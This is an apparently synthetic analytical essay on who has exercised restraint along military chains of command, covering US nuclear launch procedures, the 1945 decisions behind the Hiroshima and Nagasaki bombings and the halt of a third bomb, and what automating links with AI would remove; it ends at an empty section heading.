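# Who holds back in a military chain of command, and which links should stay human when AI carries out the orders

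## How an order to use force travels, and where it can be stopped

A military chain of command is the sequence of people and systems that prepare an order to use force, give it, pass it on and carry it out. Armed forces need obedience along that chain, since tens of thousands of people cannot act together if each follows their own judgment. They also leave a little room for disobedience. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) describes how officers at each level break a broad order, such as taking an island, into narrower ones, until somebody is steering a ship or firing at a target. At every step a subordinate can question an order that does not match what the unit sees, delay a reckless one, or refuse one that is plainly unlawful.

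Armed forces are starting to hand some of these jobs to machines, so the historical question of who has used that discretion when it mattered is now a practical one too. The richest evidence concerns nuclear weapons, and most of it is American because the United States has released far more about its arrangements than any other nuclear power (Wellerstein 2019, *NC3 Decision Making*).

The chain has six links: detecting, assessing, advising, deciding, transmitting and executing. Three kinds of people work along it. Political leaders are the civilians who can authorise force. Commanders are officers who turn a political decision into orders, or who may use force on authority a leader has delegated to them. Operators run a sensor, a weapon or a communications post.

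### One order, link by link

Suppose another country fires missiles at the United States. Infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once. Ground stations pass the data to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), to Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for the nuclear forces, and to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. These sensors, command posts and communications lines are part of the US nuclear command, control and communications system (NC3).

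Warning teams then assess what the sensors have picked up and tell their commanders how confident they are that an attack is under way. The main safeguard, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), is "dual phenomenology", which means that the assessment draws on two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar. But ground radars could pick up the missiles only about ten minutes after launch, according to Knight-Boyle (2025) in *All the King's Weapons*, a history and analysis of American launch authority, and a president under pressure might decide before the radars had reported.

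Advice comes through an emergency conference, which brings in increasingly senior people until it reaches the president. The STRATCOM commander would probably explain the strike options, which planners have prepared in advance and lawyers have reviewed. The president's copy is short enough that a former military aide compared it to a breakfast menu. None of the advisers has a veto. According to the Congressional Research Service, General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch, not the chain of command. The secretary of defense is in much the same position. Wellerstein concludes that a determined president could simply go around the secretary, although many people assume the secretary must agree.

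So the decision belongs to one person. This rule, usually called sole authority, took shape in the years just after 1945. The President and the Bomb's *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman* defines it to mean that the president may consult others, delegate the authority downwards, or lose it to a successor, but needs nobody else's consent for the order to go out. Whether people defy the order is a separate matter.

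Missiles from Russia would take around 30 minutes to arrive, and missiles from submarines near the coast perhaps half that. Because the other steps also take time, analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019), in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress required, stress that a president can always wait and keep gathering information, though in some circumstances waiting would lead to a worse position later.

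A president who chooses to strike reads out a code from a card known as the "biscuit". The code only proves to the command centre that the speaker is the president. Officers there convert the order into an Emergency Action Message, reportedly about 150 characters long, which contains the chosen plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the weapons. Knight-Boyle estimates that this step takes about one minute.

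The crews who execute the order open a safe and compare the codes in the message with their own codes. On a submarine, four people reportedly have to take part, and the missiles would be ready in about 15 minutes. Land-based missiles can launch in two minutes. Each squadron of 50 missiles has five crews of two officers. A crew casts one vote by turning its two keys together, and two votes are enough to launch. The missiles could therefore launch even if three crews refused, and nobody could recall them.

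Where an order can be stopped depends a good deal on who initiates it. The political scientist Peter Feaver separates cases in which the military wakes the president from cases in which the president wakes the military. In the second kind, there is no incoming attack and no deadline, so officers can ask questions. General Robert Kehler, a former head of STRATCOM, told Knight-Boyle that an officer who receives such an order out of the blue should first ask for more information, and must in the end refuse if the order is illegal. One of his successors, General John Hyten, said in 2017 that he would offer the president alternatives to an illegal strike (Insinna 2017, *Head of US nuke operations would push back on illegal launch order*). The Congressional Research Service likewise expects legal doubts to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than a refusal.

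Wellerstein finds this less comforting. He reads Senate testimony from 2017 as showing that the military treated the problem narrowly, as a matter of the laws of war, and had no formal procedure for a president who insists. Greg Weaver, a former Joint Staff official, told Knight-Boyle that he worried little about a president who goes mad in peacetime and more about one who is erratic in a war, when a legal justification is easier to find.

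Refusal on legal grounds is unlikely below the command centre. A missile officer underground has a valid message and almost no idea why it was sent, and orders that arrive through the proper channel are presumed lawful. Disobeying a lawful order can bring up to five years' confinement in peacetime and death in wartime. Knight-Boyle concludes that only the senior officers at the command centre and the STRATCOM commander would know enough to call an order illegal. That conclusion doesn't extend to operators at warning posts, who have to judge whether the attack on the screen is real rather than whether an order is legal.

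### What counts as restraint

Restraint here means not using force, or delaying its use, despite having the means and either the authority to use it, an order to use it, or a warning that calls for it. A president who waits for radar data shows restraint, and so does an officer who asks for an order to be repeated, even if the strike later goes ahead.

The definition excludes several similar cases. One is lacking the means to use force. For some years after 1946 a civilian agency kept the American atomic bombs, so generals who had no access to them were not holding back when they didn't use them. Another is having the means but no authority to use them, no order and no warning. Until 1997 the crews of American missile submarines had some technical ability to launch without contact with their superiors, but a crew that didn't launch during a quiet patrol was not holding back, because it had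 nothing to resist.

The last is never being asked, which is easy to overlook. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, worried about President Nixon's state of mind, told officers to check with him or with Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before acting on a nuclear order. No such order came, so we don't know what Schlesinger would have done or whether anyone would have listened to him, which they had no obligation to do. Kehler and Hyten are well informed, but their assurances are also untested forecasts of their own behaviour.

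### Always and never

The Defense Department wants NC3 to ensure that the forces carry out an authorised order (positive control) and to prevent accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons (negative control). Feaver calls the tension between the two the "always/never dilemma". In a passage on the dilemma, reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, the political scientist Scott Sagan says that political leaders have asked the military to do the impossible.

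A step that can stop a wrong order can usually stop a right one too. Civilian custody of the bombs was very strong negative control, but it would also have slowed a response to a surprise attack. Waiting for a second sensor guards against a false alarm but uses up minutes that the president may want. The voting rule for land-based missiles is a compromise between preventing a wrong launch and ensuring that a right one can go ahead. A launch takes the votes of two crews, so no single crew can start one and the loss of three crews cannot prevent one. This holds whether the three crews have been killed by an enemy warhead or have refused on grounds of conscience.

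From the standpoint of positive control, a person who hesitates makes the system less reliable. The Nautilus Institute's *ANALYSIS OF USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* quotes STRATCOM's definition of its measure for this, the probability that crews receive a valid message and perform every action needed to commit a weapon. A crew that reconsiders and declines to act lowers that probability just as a broken radio does.

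The two aims do not always conflict. Chambers and colleagues point to weapon designs that both reduced the risk of accidents and made the weapons more useful to the military. Forces that can survive a first strike also serve both aims, because they make it less risky to wait.

### Authority given in advance

Leaders have sometimes tried to escape the dilemma through predelegation, which means authorising subordinates in advance to use a weapon in stated circumstances. President Eisenhower did this in April 1956 for air defence against bombers attacking American territory. In 1959 he went further and approved instructions that let certain commanders answer a major attack with nuclear weapons if they had no time to consult the president or could not reach him. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, warned President Kennedy that a subordinate facing a large Russian action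 "could start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Later presidents cut the practice back, and the last such formal authority appears to have ended in 1992.

A standing order keeps authorising force until someone cancels it. Under the July 1945 directive for the atomic bombing of Japan, the air force was to drop the first bomb and then more on the listed targets as soon as the bombs were ready. From 1957 to 1968 the United States also had standing instructions, codenamed "Furtherance", for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. President Johnson revised them after all the advisers at a meeting in October 1968 urged him to.

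Predelegation moves the decision to a commander, who can still hold back. Under a standing order, force follows unless somebody calls it off, whereas ordinarily no force follows if the leader stays silent. Something similar may survive today. An article in War on the Rocks argues that the American system stays ready for further strikes, instead of resetting, once the forces have executed a president's first launch order. A president who meant to authorise one limited strike may therefore have opened the way to more.

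### Five questions for any case

Stories about people who prevented a catastrophe are attractive, and some of them are better than the evidence. Five questions help to sort them.

1. Who had authority? A person may have held it outright, by delegation, or not at all.
2. What did they believe? Someone who thinks a warning is false is making a judgment about facts. Someone who thinks it is real and still will not fire is doing something else, and the two may not be equally common.
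3. What did they do? Refusing, delaying, asking again and reporting a doubt upwards are different acts.
4. Would force otherwise have followed? This is the hardest to answer, since it turns on what other people would have done next.
5. Who else could still have stopped it?

A missile crew that receives a valid order and does not turn its keys shows restraint, because it has both the order and the means to carry it out. But its refusal by itself would not prevent any launch, since four other crews could supply the two votes needed to launch. A refusal by the senior officer at the command centre, before the message went out, might have prevented the launch.

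### When a machine takes over a link

Any link in the chain can be automated, to very different degrees. The mildest form is decision support, in which software gathers, ranks or interprets information, or proposes options, for a person who decides. Chambers and colleagues suggested better decision-support tools so that a president could understand a crisis sooner. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that software can influence a nuclear decision without making it, even when the software is outside the nuclear system. An AI program that sorts ordinary surveillance data may affect what a leader is told without the leader knowing that AI was involved.

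In a stronger form of automation, the machine does the link's work and a person approves the result or can interrupt it. In the strongest form, the machine does the work with no person in the link. Torges sees this beginning at the bottom of the chain, with drones that fly beside a crewed aircraft in place of human wingmen, who could have hesitated. The next step is a lead drone that receives a task, such as suppressing the air defences in one sector, and divides it among a swarm. In principle, the process could continue up the chain until one person gives orders to a force made up entirely of machines. American policy is to keep a human "in the loop" for nuclear decisions, but how much that covers depends on which links have people in them.

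How much restraint such a change would remove depends on who has been holding back. If it was mostly political leaders, a force of obedient machines under a careful president might lose little. If it was commanders, who queried, softened or delayed orders, the danger lies in automating the middle of the chain. If it was operators, who doubted a screen or refused to fire, automation is already removing the safeguard. Or much of the credit may belong to locks, delay and luck rather than to anyone's judgment. Under the directive of July 1945, the air force was to drop the first atomic bomb as soon as the weather allowed visual bombing after about 3 August, so a cloudy week over Japan would have postponed the attack without anyone holding back.

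## Who could have held back before Nagasaki

Weather over Japan delayed the Hiroshima mission until 6 August, according to the essay *Were there alternatives to the atomic bombings* (2015). Three days later another crew bombed Nagasaki, and nobody in Washington had made a new decision to send them.

Many people had some chance to prevent, redirect or postpone the second attack, and most of them left records. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005) collects the memoranda, diaries and cables that historians still argue over, covering the chain from the advisers in Washington down to the commanders in the Pacific. For the bomber crew, we depend mostly on what the participants said decades later.

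### Advisers who objected

The planners settled on cities early. In May 1945 a Target Committee of officers and scientists was looking for "a large urban area of more than three miles diameter". It worked under General Leslie Groves, who led the Manhattan Project to build the bomb. *A "purely military" target* (Wellerstein, 2018) quotes the committee's reasoning that a bomb aimed at a small, isolated military site might miss and be wasted, so any such site had to lie inside a much larger area that the blast would also damage.

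On 29 May General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff, spoke to John McCloy, the assistant secretary of war, about the "opprobrium" that might follow if the United States used such force without enough thought. Burr reads this as an apparent dissent from the Target Committee. The historian Barton Bernstein sees Marshall and Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, as caught between an older morality that forbade the intentional killing of noncombatants and a newer one that accepted almost total war. Marshall's later conduct fits that description, since he was well placed to change the kind of target but in July approved an order that named four cities.

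Two days after Marshall's conversation, Stimson chaired a meeting of the Interim Committee, a group of civilian advisers whose main job was to plan postwar policy but who also discussed how to use the bomb. The members wanted the greatest psychological effect and agreed that the best target would be a vital war plant "closely surrounded by workers' houses". Bernstein calls this an uneasy endorsement of terror bombing, since families lived in those houses. In June the committee's secretary noted its view that the attack should come without warning, and on 21 June the members repeated that it should come at the earliest opportunity.

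At the same meeting the committee recommended revoking the part of the wartime Quebec agreement that barred Britain and the United States from using the bomb against a third country without each other's consent. That clause gave a foreign government one of the few formal vetoes over the bomb.

The firmest objections came from people with less influence. James Franck, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, chaired a committee of Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago that opposed a surprise attack on Japan and proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island. The committee expected a surprise attack to start an arms race and make international control of the weapon much harder. Arthur Compton, who directed their laboratory, sent the report to Stimson on 12 June and added his own doubts about it. Four days later Compton joined Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence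 in recommending early military use, though they wanted the United States to tell its main allies about the project first.

Groves later argued against a demonstration on practical grounds. It would have given up surprise and put the bomber's crew in more danger afterwards. A Japanese observer who watched a device explode on a tower also could not have known whether the Americans could deliver one by air or had another.

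Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the Navy, wrote on 27 June that Japan should receive a "preliminary warning" so that the United States would keep its standing as a humanitarian nation. Historians disagree about whether he raised this with President Truman. Gar Alperovitz cites evidence that he did, and that Truman replied that he had already looked into the matter thoroughly. Bernstein answers that Bard later denied any such meeting and that the White House appointment logs support his denial.

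The physicist Leo Szilard made the last attempt in July, with a petition that about 68 project scientists signed. They warned of an arms race and asked Truman to publish detailed surrender terms, but did not explicitly reject military use of the bomb. Truman had already left for the Allied conference at Potsdam, in Germany, and never saw the petition.

None of the objectors had authority to use the bomb or orders to use it, so they could only recommend restraint. They variously proposed a demonstration, a warning and published terms. Any of these could have failed to bring a surrender, and the question of bombing a city would then have come up again. Stimson's assistant George Harrison summarised the Franck report for him on 26 June and passed on Bard's memorandum two days later, so Stimson had both objections in writing about a month before he approved the order.

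### Stimson and Kyoto

Stimson did have authority, and he used it to save one city: Kyoto, Japan's former capital and Groves's preferred target. In an interview of about 1963, Groves said that Kyoto would have been the first city bombed and that it ought to put up a statue to Stimson. Wellerstein discusses the interview in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, his 2025 book on Truman and the bomb, and warns that Groves's memories are late and self-justifying. Here, though, Groves was crediting a man who had overruled him, which makes the story easier to believe.

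By Groves's account, Stimson rejected Kyoto as soon as he heard the name. Groves asked him to reconsider many times, once by cable to Potsdam, and gave up only after Truman took Stimson's side. A decision to spare a city also has to pass down the chain of command, and Groves recalled that this one had not reached everyone. The bomber force on Guam knew that Kyoto was off limits, but the air force getting ready on Okinawa did not, and it might have burned the city with ordinary incendiaries if Groves had not raised the matter with General Henry Arnold, the head of the Army Air Forces.

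Stimson's reasons were partly strategic. According to his diary for 24 July, he told Truman that destroying Kyoto might leave the Japanese too bitter to side with the United States rather than the Soviet Union after the war, and Truman agreed emphatically. Wellerstein recounts that Stimson had also warned Truman that bombing cities might earn the United States a reputation for "outdoing Hitler in atrocities". Yet when Stimson expressed his doubts about area bombing on 6 June, he also raised the problem of finding targets for the atomic bomb.

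In *Plan of Operations*, Groves (1945) sent Marshall a draft order on 24 July that named Hiroshima, Kokura and Niigata as targets. The order that went out the next day also named Nagasaki, which Groves later said the planners had added after they lost Kyoto. Stimson's refusal to allow an attack on Kyoto is the clearest act of restraint in the chain before 9 August, because he had the authority to stop the attack and it would almost certainly have gone ahead otherwise. His refusal changed where a bomb would fall but did not reduce the number of bombs.

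### What Truman knew

Truman received his first full briefing on the bomb on 25 April, soon after he became president. Groves brought a 23-page report, the meeting lasted no more than 45 minutes, and Truman kept breaking off to complain that he didn't like reading papers. Groves later described Truman's part as non-interference, basically a decision not to upset the existing plan. But he was equally clear that if Truman had said no, there would have been no bombing.

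It is harder to tell what Truman thought he was allowing to go ahead. On 25 July he wrote in a private journal that he had told Stimson to aim the bomb at "military objectives and soldiers and sailors" and to spare women and children. He added that the target would be "a purely military one", but none of the four cities on the target list was purely military.

Wellerstein thinks Truman believed Hiroshima was a military installation and learned only after the attack that it was a city with a base in it. In *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein’s The Most Awful Responsibility*, a review of Wellerstein's book, Ross explains how the mistake could have happened. Stimson was so determined to save Kyoto that he exaggerated the contrast between a civilian Kyoto and a military Hiroshima, and Truman took the contrast literally. Wellerstein also thinks the Nagasaki attack surprised Truman.

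In the more familiar reading, Truman knew what was coming and agreed to it. Prologue Magazine's *'Release When Ready'* (2005), published by the National Archives, infers from Truman's diary that he had decided by 25 July to use the bomb if Japan rejected the Allied ultimatum. A few days later he approved the press statement that would announce the attack, which the article treats as implied final approval. Malloy (2023) thinks somebody almost certainly discussed the strike order with Truman, although Truman never signed it. In a December 1945 speech, Truman said he had made the terrible decision at Potsdam. Wellerstein thinks this speech misrepresents what happened.

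Bernstein and the historian Richard Frank take a middle position. They read the words about military objectives as a sign that Truman either did not understand the bomb's power or was deceiving himself about the targets.

According to the Truman Library Institute's *2026 Truman Book Award Winner Revisits Truman and the Bomb* (2026), Wellerstein mostly reinterprets documents that historians have often cited. He also found one less familiar set of papers, the drafts of Truman's radio address of 9 August, which bear directly on Hiroshima.

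Truman wrote the first draft of the address on the ship home from Europe. The second draft, written after the bombing, described Hiroshima as "purely a military base" and said the Americans had wanted to spare women, children and innocent civilians. Those phrases closely match his private journal. On the morning of 8 August, Stimson showed Truman an aerial photograph of the ruined city. In the address he delivered the following evening, Truman left out "purely" and said the aim had been to avoid killing civilians "insofar as possible". Wellerstein thinks the photograph and the first casualty reports corrected Truman's mistake.

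This argument has weaknesses, and Wellerstein himself says it isn't conclusive. The fifth draft borrows from a letter dated 8 August but still has the word "purely", so the word may have stayed in the speech for some hours after Truman saw the photograph. The speech was also public, and on the day of the broadcast the War Department was instructing officials by memorandum to keep describing American targets as military. That could explain the language even if Truman was not confused. The journal is better evidence because it was private, but Truman did not normally keep a diary, and Wellerstein allows that Truman may have kept this one as raw material for later statements.

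If Stimson told Truman in their conversation of 6 June that he worried the bombing of cities might leave no good target for the atomic bomb, Truman had some reason to realise that the target would be a city.

I think the evidence on Hiroshima leans towards Wellerstein's account of what Truman believed. Truman probably did picture a much more military target than the city the crew bombed. We can't tell from the evidence whether he had been misled or had avoided finding out, because he would have written the same sentences if he had been deceiving himself.

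On 24 July Stimson showed Truman a telegram with the dates when atomic bombs were expected to be ready. The first bomb "of tested type", meaning the plutonium bomb, would be ready about 6 August and the second about 24 August, with perhaps three more in September and seven or more in December. The telegram left out the untested uranium bomb, which would be ready at nearly the same time as the first plutonium bomb and which the Americans dropped on Hiroshima. A reader who missed the distinction between the two types would have expected one bomb in early August and then a pause of more than two weeks.

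Three months earlier, Truman had received information that would have corrected this. Groves's April report gave a date of about 1 August for the uranium bomb and later that month for the plutonium bomb, but the report was long and Truman had not wanted to read it.

The claim that Truman had no clear warning that the second bomb would follow within three days is well supported. Publishers Weekly's *The Most Awful Responsibility*, a review of the book, quotes Wellerstein as writing that Truman "almost certainly had no clue" about the next bomb. Thomas (2026), in *Q&A*, an interview with Wellerstein, summarises Wellerstein's claim as no forewarning that the Americans would drop a second bomb at all. That summary goes too far if it means that Truman expected only one bomb, because the telegram promised a series and the drafts of his speech threatened Japan with more.

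The strike order would have given Truman that warning, or at least a strong hint of it. Most historians assume that he saw it, but Wellerstein told Thomas that he has found no evidence from the time that Truman did, and that Stimson and Marshall would not necessarily have thought Truman needed to see it. A copy with Truman's initials, or a note of a conversation about the order's second paragraph, would do much to settle the dispute.

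### The order of 25 July

Handy (1945) gave the order in four short paragraphs in *Memo for General Carl Spaatz*. General Thomas Handy was acting chief of staff while Marshall was at Potsdam, and Spaatz commanded the Army's strategic air forces in the Pacific. In the first paragraph, Handy ordered the 509th Composite Group, the bomber unit trained for the job, to drop the first bomb on one of the four cities once the weather was clear enough to aim by sight. In the second, he ordered it to drop more bombs on the same targets "as soon as made ready by the project staff".

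Handy's order named only Stimson and Marshall as having approved it. It mentioned the president only in its third paragraph, which reserved the release of all information about the weapon to him and Stimson. A commander in the Pacific therefore needed specific permission from Washington to issue a press communiqué about an atomic attack, but no further permission to carry out a second attack.

The order was put in writing partly because the air commanders asked Marshall for formal authorisation. Burr writes that they apparently did not want to take responsibility for the first use of nuclear weapons on cities. On 22 July Marshall asked Handy for a draft, Groves wrote one, and the text went to Potsdam for approval. This request was the closest the commanders came to hesitating in 1945, and it resembles an officer asking for an order to be confirmed. But it caused no delay, since the first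 bomb would not be ready until about the beginning of August. Once the commanders had the document, they had less reason to ask again, because responsibility lay with the people who had approved it.

Their request also made the second attack easier. They had wanted cover for the first use of the bomb, but Groves's draft was a standing order that applied to every later use as well. According to *Meditations*, an essay on the historians' quarrel, planners expected to drop as many atomic bombs as necessary. The order suited that expectation because it set no limit on the number.

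Under the order's second paragraph, the next attack depended on when the technical staff on Tinian, the island base in the Pacific, finished assembling a bomb. Groves had told Marshall that there must initially be three days between bombs, but the order does not include this requirement. Weather had delayed the Hiroshima attack by a few days. The next mission was first due on 11 August, but when the forecast for that day turned bad, the date moved up to 9 August, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Near Failure at Nagasaki* (2011) recounts.

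Between the two bombings, on 8 August, the Soviet Union declared war on Japan. In Tokyo, Foreign Minister Shigenori Togo had already urged the cabinet to surrender, the emperor had told him that an early end to the war was the priority, and the Supreme War Council was due to meet on the 9th. The Americans knew about the Soviet declaration but not what the emperor had said. The July order did not require anyone to stop and consider whether the declaration changed anything.

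Truman and Stimson had one late opportunity to hold back the second bomb. They met at the White House at 10:45 a.m. on 8 August, Washington time, when the Nagasaki bomber was still on the ground at Tinian, two or three hours from take-off. Stimson described the destruction at Hiroshima and urged Truman to treat the Japanese with tact to hasten a surrender. Truman spoke of his terrible responsibility. In his summary of the conversation, Burr mentions postwar legislation on atomic energy but not a second attack.

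Historians disagree about whether a pause would have made a difference. Bernstein and Martin Sherwin argue that leaders in Washington could have avoided bombing Nagasaki if they had kept tight control instead of delegating delivery to Groves, because the first bomb and the Soviet attack would have been enough to bring surrender. Robert Maddox replies that without a second bomb Japanese hardliners could have explained away the first. Arms Control Wonk (2016), a blog on nuclear policy, carried the more modest argument that Truman and Stimson should at least have waited longer than three days. This argument doesn't depend on knowing what Tokyo would have done. Waiting would have delayed any second bombing, and the order of 25 July could have remained in force afterwards.

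### Over Kokura and Nagasaki

The target on 9 August was Kokura, which had one of the largest arsenals in Japan. Nagasaki was the alternative. Major Charles Sweeney, aged 25, commanded the mission and flew the bomber, *Bockscar*. Commander Frederick Ashworth, a naval officer, was in charge of the bomb. Most of what follows comes from an account in Air & Space Forces Magazine that draws on memoirs and interviews.

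Sweeney could have called the mission off before it began. His flight engineer found that 600 of the plane's 7,250 gallons of fuel were stuck in a reserve tank with a failed pump. Colonel Paul Tibbets, who commanded the unit and had flown the Hiroshima mission, told Sweeney that the plane didn't need that fuel but that Sweeney had the authority to cancel. Sweeney decided to go. At the rendezvous off southern Japan, one of the two accompanying planes failed to appear because its pilot was circling 9,000 feet too high. Sweeney waited 45 minutes, although his orders were to wait 15.

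A weather plane had reported clear skies over Kokura. By the time *Bockscar* arrived, smoke from a firebomb raid on a neighbouring town had drifted over the arsenal. The crew had strict instructions to bomb only a target the bombardier could see. The bombardier, Captain Kermit Beahan, could not see the arsenal on the first run, or on two more from other directions, and he did not release the bomb.

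Kokura escaped because the crew obeyed a rule meant to ensure accuracy. Nobody in these accounts wanted to spare the city, and the crew's three attempts to bomb it suggest the opposite. Still, the rule worked as a check. The crew had the bomb, the order and the target beneath them, but they did not drop the bomb because one condition was not met. Tibbets later said that they had used so much fuel by then that they should have abandoned the mission.

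Sweeney flew on to Nagasaki, which lay roughly on the way to the nearest American airfield, on Okinawa. He found heavy cloud and had fuel for only one bombing run. He proposed to Ashworth that they bomb by radar, against explicit orders, and Ashworth agreed. Twenty-five seconds before release, Beahan shouted that he could see through a gap in the cloud. He took control, picked a new aiming point in the industrial valley and dropped the bomb by sight. It killed about 40,000 people at once.

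Turning back would have been dangerous too. The crew would have had to drop the bomb in the sea or land on Okinawa with a live weapon of about 10,000 pounds on board. Even after dropping it on Nagasaki, they landed with seven gallons of usable fuel. Their choice is understandable, but they had set aside the rule that had stopped them from bombing Kokura about an hour earlier. They avoided openly breaking it only because of the gap in the cloud.

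The men involved later disagreed about who was responsible. Sweeney blamed the pilot of the missing plane for the delay and said he had consulted Ashworth about radar to keep harmony between the services. Ashworth denied pressing Sweeney to wait at the rendezvous, but admitted that he had suggested trying another direction after the first run over Kokura. He also thought the Army had chosen the wrong pilot. Tibbets blamed both Sweeney and Ashworth. He thought Ashworth had authority only to arm the bomb and to forbid a drop if the detonating system failed.

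Groves's plan of 24 July suggests a larger role for Ashworth. It placed two technical officers on the bombing plane to give "final judgment" if an emergency forced a departure from the tactical plan, and it named Ashworth as a possible senior officer for the first flight. Later bombs were to go "in the same manner". If those terms still applied on 9 August, Ashworth's agreement to a radar approach was close to the kind of decision Groves wanted a technical officer to make, and the breach of orders looks less clear. If the mission orders replaced those terms, Sweeney was in sole command and had no permission to bomb blind. The magazine states firmly that Sweeney was in command, but it does not discuss Groves's plan.

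It is hard to establish much more. General Curtis LeMay, chief of staff to Spaatz, decided that an investigation would serve no purpose, so there was no inquiry to collect statements while memories were fresh. Sweeney published his version in 1997, Ashworth sent the publisher a list of mistakes, and Tibbets added a critical chapter to his memoirs the next year. The most useful witness may be Fred Olivi, the third pilot, who worked from a diary he had written in 1945 and had no conduct to defend. The quarrel is mainly over who was to blame for the delay and the fuel, and nobody in it claims to have argued for taking the bomb home.

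### The chain before Nagasaki

The halt that Truman ordered on 10 August came too late to affect any of these entries.

| Link | Authority held | Belief | Action | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising: Marshall | Could advise Stimson and shape Army orders | Ill-considered use would bring opprobrium | Raised doubts in May, approved the order in July | No visible change in the targets |
| Advising: Interim Committee | Advice only | A great psychological shock was desirable | Recommended early use, without warning, on a war plant among houses | Strengthened the existing plan |
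| Advising: Franck, Bard, Szilard | Advice only | A surprise attack would start an arms race or damage America's standing | Asked for a demonstration, a warning or published terms | No visible change in the order |
| Deciding: Stimson | Could reject targets and approve the order | Destroying Kyoto would embitter postwar Japan | Removed Kyoto, approved the order | Kyoto survived, and Nagasaki joined the list |
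| Deciding: Truman | Could stop the bombing | Disputed: he either misunderstood the target and timing, or knew and agreed | Supported Stimson on Kyoto and otherwise let the plan run | The second attack needed no decision from him |
| Transmitting: air commanders | Authority under the July order | Did not want responsibility for the first use on cities | Asked for a written order, then followed it | No delay, and standing authority for later bombs |
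| Preparing the bomb: Groves and his staff | Controlled when a bomb was ready | Using the bomb would shorten the war | Kept to a minimum gap of three days | A second bomb was ready by 9 August |
| Executing: *Bockscar* over Kokura | Could bomb only a visible target, or abandon the mission | Could not see the arsenal | Made three runs and did not drop | Kokura escaped, and the crew flew to Nagasaki |
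| Executing: *Bockscar* over Nagasaki | Same rule, with emergency authority in dispute | Had fuel for one run | Approached by radar, then dropped by sight | About 40,000 people died at once |

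## Who stopped the third atomic bomb

On the morning of 10 August 1945, the day after the Nagasaki attack, the July order was still in force, and the Americans had not yet bombed two of its four cities, Kokura and Niigata. Wellerstein (2020) notes in *Did the U.S. plan to drop more than two atomic bombs* that the officers on Tinian had used the second bomb under this order without consulting Washington, and they could have used a third the same way. Later that day, Marshall wrote that the next bomb needed the president's authority. Japan surrendered four days later. Truman, Marshall and Groves all have some claim to have stopped the third bomb, though possibly nobody needed to stop it.

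### 10 August: the memo and the cabinet meeting

Groves (1945) sent Marshall a three-sentence memorandum that day about the next plutonium bomb. It had been scheduled to be ready for the first good weather after 24 August, but Groves's staff had gained four days in manufacture. He expected to ship the last components from New Mexico on 12 or 13 August, so that the air force could drop the bomb in the first suitable weather after 17 or 18 August. Groves did not ask for a decision, and the July order did not require him to get one.

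Marshall handwrote a reply at the bottom, signed it and dated it 10 August: "It is not to be released over Japan without express authority from the President." The note is firm evidence that the Army's most senior officer now treated the next atomic attack as Truman's decision, but it doesn't establish that Truman had told him to.

We depend on the diary of Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, for evidence that Truman gave the order to stop. *Groves to Marshall on third atomic bomb (with reply)* (Wellerstein, 2018) quotes Wallace's entry on that afternoon's cabinet meeting. Truman told the cabinet that "he had given orders to stop atomic bombing", because "the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible". He disliked the idea of killing "all those kids". Wallace wrote this down the same day and had no obvious reason to invent it, but he was recording what Truman said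 and did not see him give the order. The closest thing to a written version of the order is Marshall's note.

Truman doesn't mention halting the bombing in the diary entry transcribed by the Truman Library (1945). He describes a meeting at 10:15 that morning with Groves, Stimson and others about how much to publish on the bomb. He then discussed the Japanese surrender offer over lunch and took it to the cabinet afterwards. The omission is only weak evidence that he didn't halt the bombing, because he mentions a telephone call from "later in the week" and so must have written at least part of the entry days afterwards.

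Marshall dated his note 10 August but gave no hour, and nobody has established when that day he wrote it. Burr reads the note as Marshall carrying out Truman's instructions, which fits Wallace's wording, since Truman spoke to the cabinet of an order he had already given. But Marshall might have read the memo, decided for himself that a third bomb was a matter for the president, and found afterwards that Truman agreed. In 2020 Wellerstein wrote that Truman learned of the new schedule and responded immediately. In his later notes on the document, he says the exact circumstances in which Marshall saw the memo and replied are not clear, and this more cautious version is better. A timed record of a conversation between Truman and Marshall that day would probably settle the matter.

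Whether Truman spoke first or Marshall wrote first affects Marshall's share of the credit more than Truman's. If Truman spoke first, Marshall was passing on an order. If Marshall wrote first, a commander was the first to hold back, by referring the decision to a civilian. Either way, Truman had claimed the decision by the time the cabinet met.

Truman's motive is also uncertain. Wallace's entry points to horror at the deaths, and Bernstein thinks the remark about "kids" shows Truman belatedly recognizing that the bomb caused mass casualties. OSTI's *Japan Surrenders (August 10-15, 1945)*, a history from the US Department of Energy, instead describes a halt for as long as the surrender negotiations lasted. Some historians think Truman feared that another atomic attack would disrupt the talks.

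The surrender offer seems to explain the timing better. Truman saw the photograph of Hiroshima on 8 August and did not stop anything. By midday on the 10th he had an offer from Tokyo to accept the Allied terms if the emperor kept his prerogatives. But the Nagasaki attack came between those dates, and if it surprised him, as Wellerstein believes, it gave him a separate reason to step in.

Meanwhile, the commanders were preparing to drop more atomic bombs. With only two cities left on the list, Groves asked for more targets on 10 August, and his deputy, General Kenneth Nichols, suggested Tokyo. Spaatz cabled from the Pacific the same day to "strongly recommend" Tokyo. He conceded that a city the Americans had not burned would show more destruction, but he thought the effect on government officials mattered more. LeMay asked for facilities on Okinawa to assemble atomic bombs.

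Spaatz would have had to ask about Tokyo even without the new rule, because *Official Bombing Order, July 25, 1945* (Handy, 1945) reserved any target outside its four listed cities for further instructions. Under that order, he could attack Kokura and Niigata without asking, since both were on the list. That his cable recommended an attack on Tokyo instead of planning one is therefore not evidence that the new rule had reached the Pacific.

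### Did Groves hold back the shipment?

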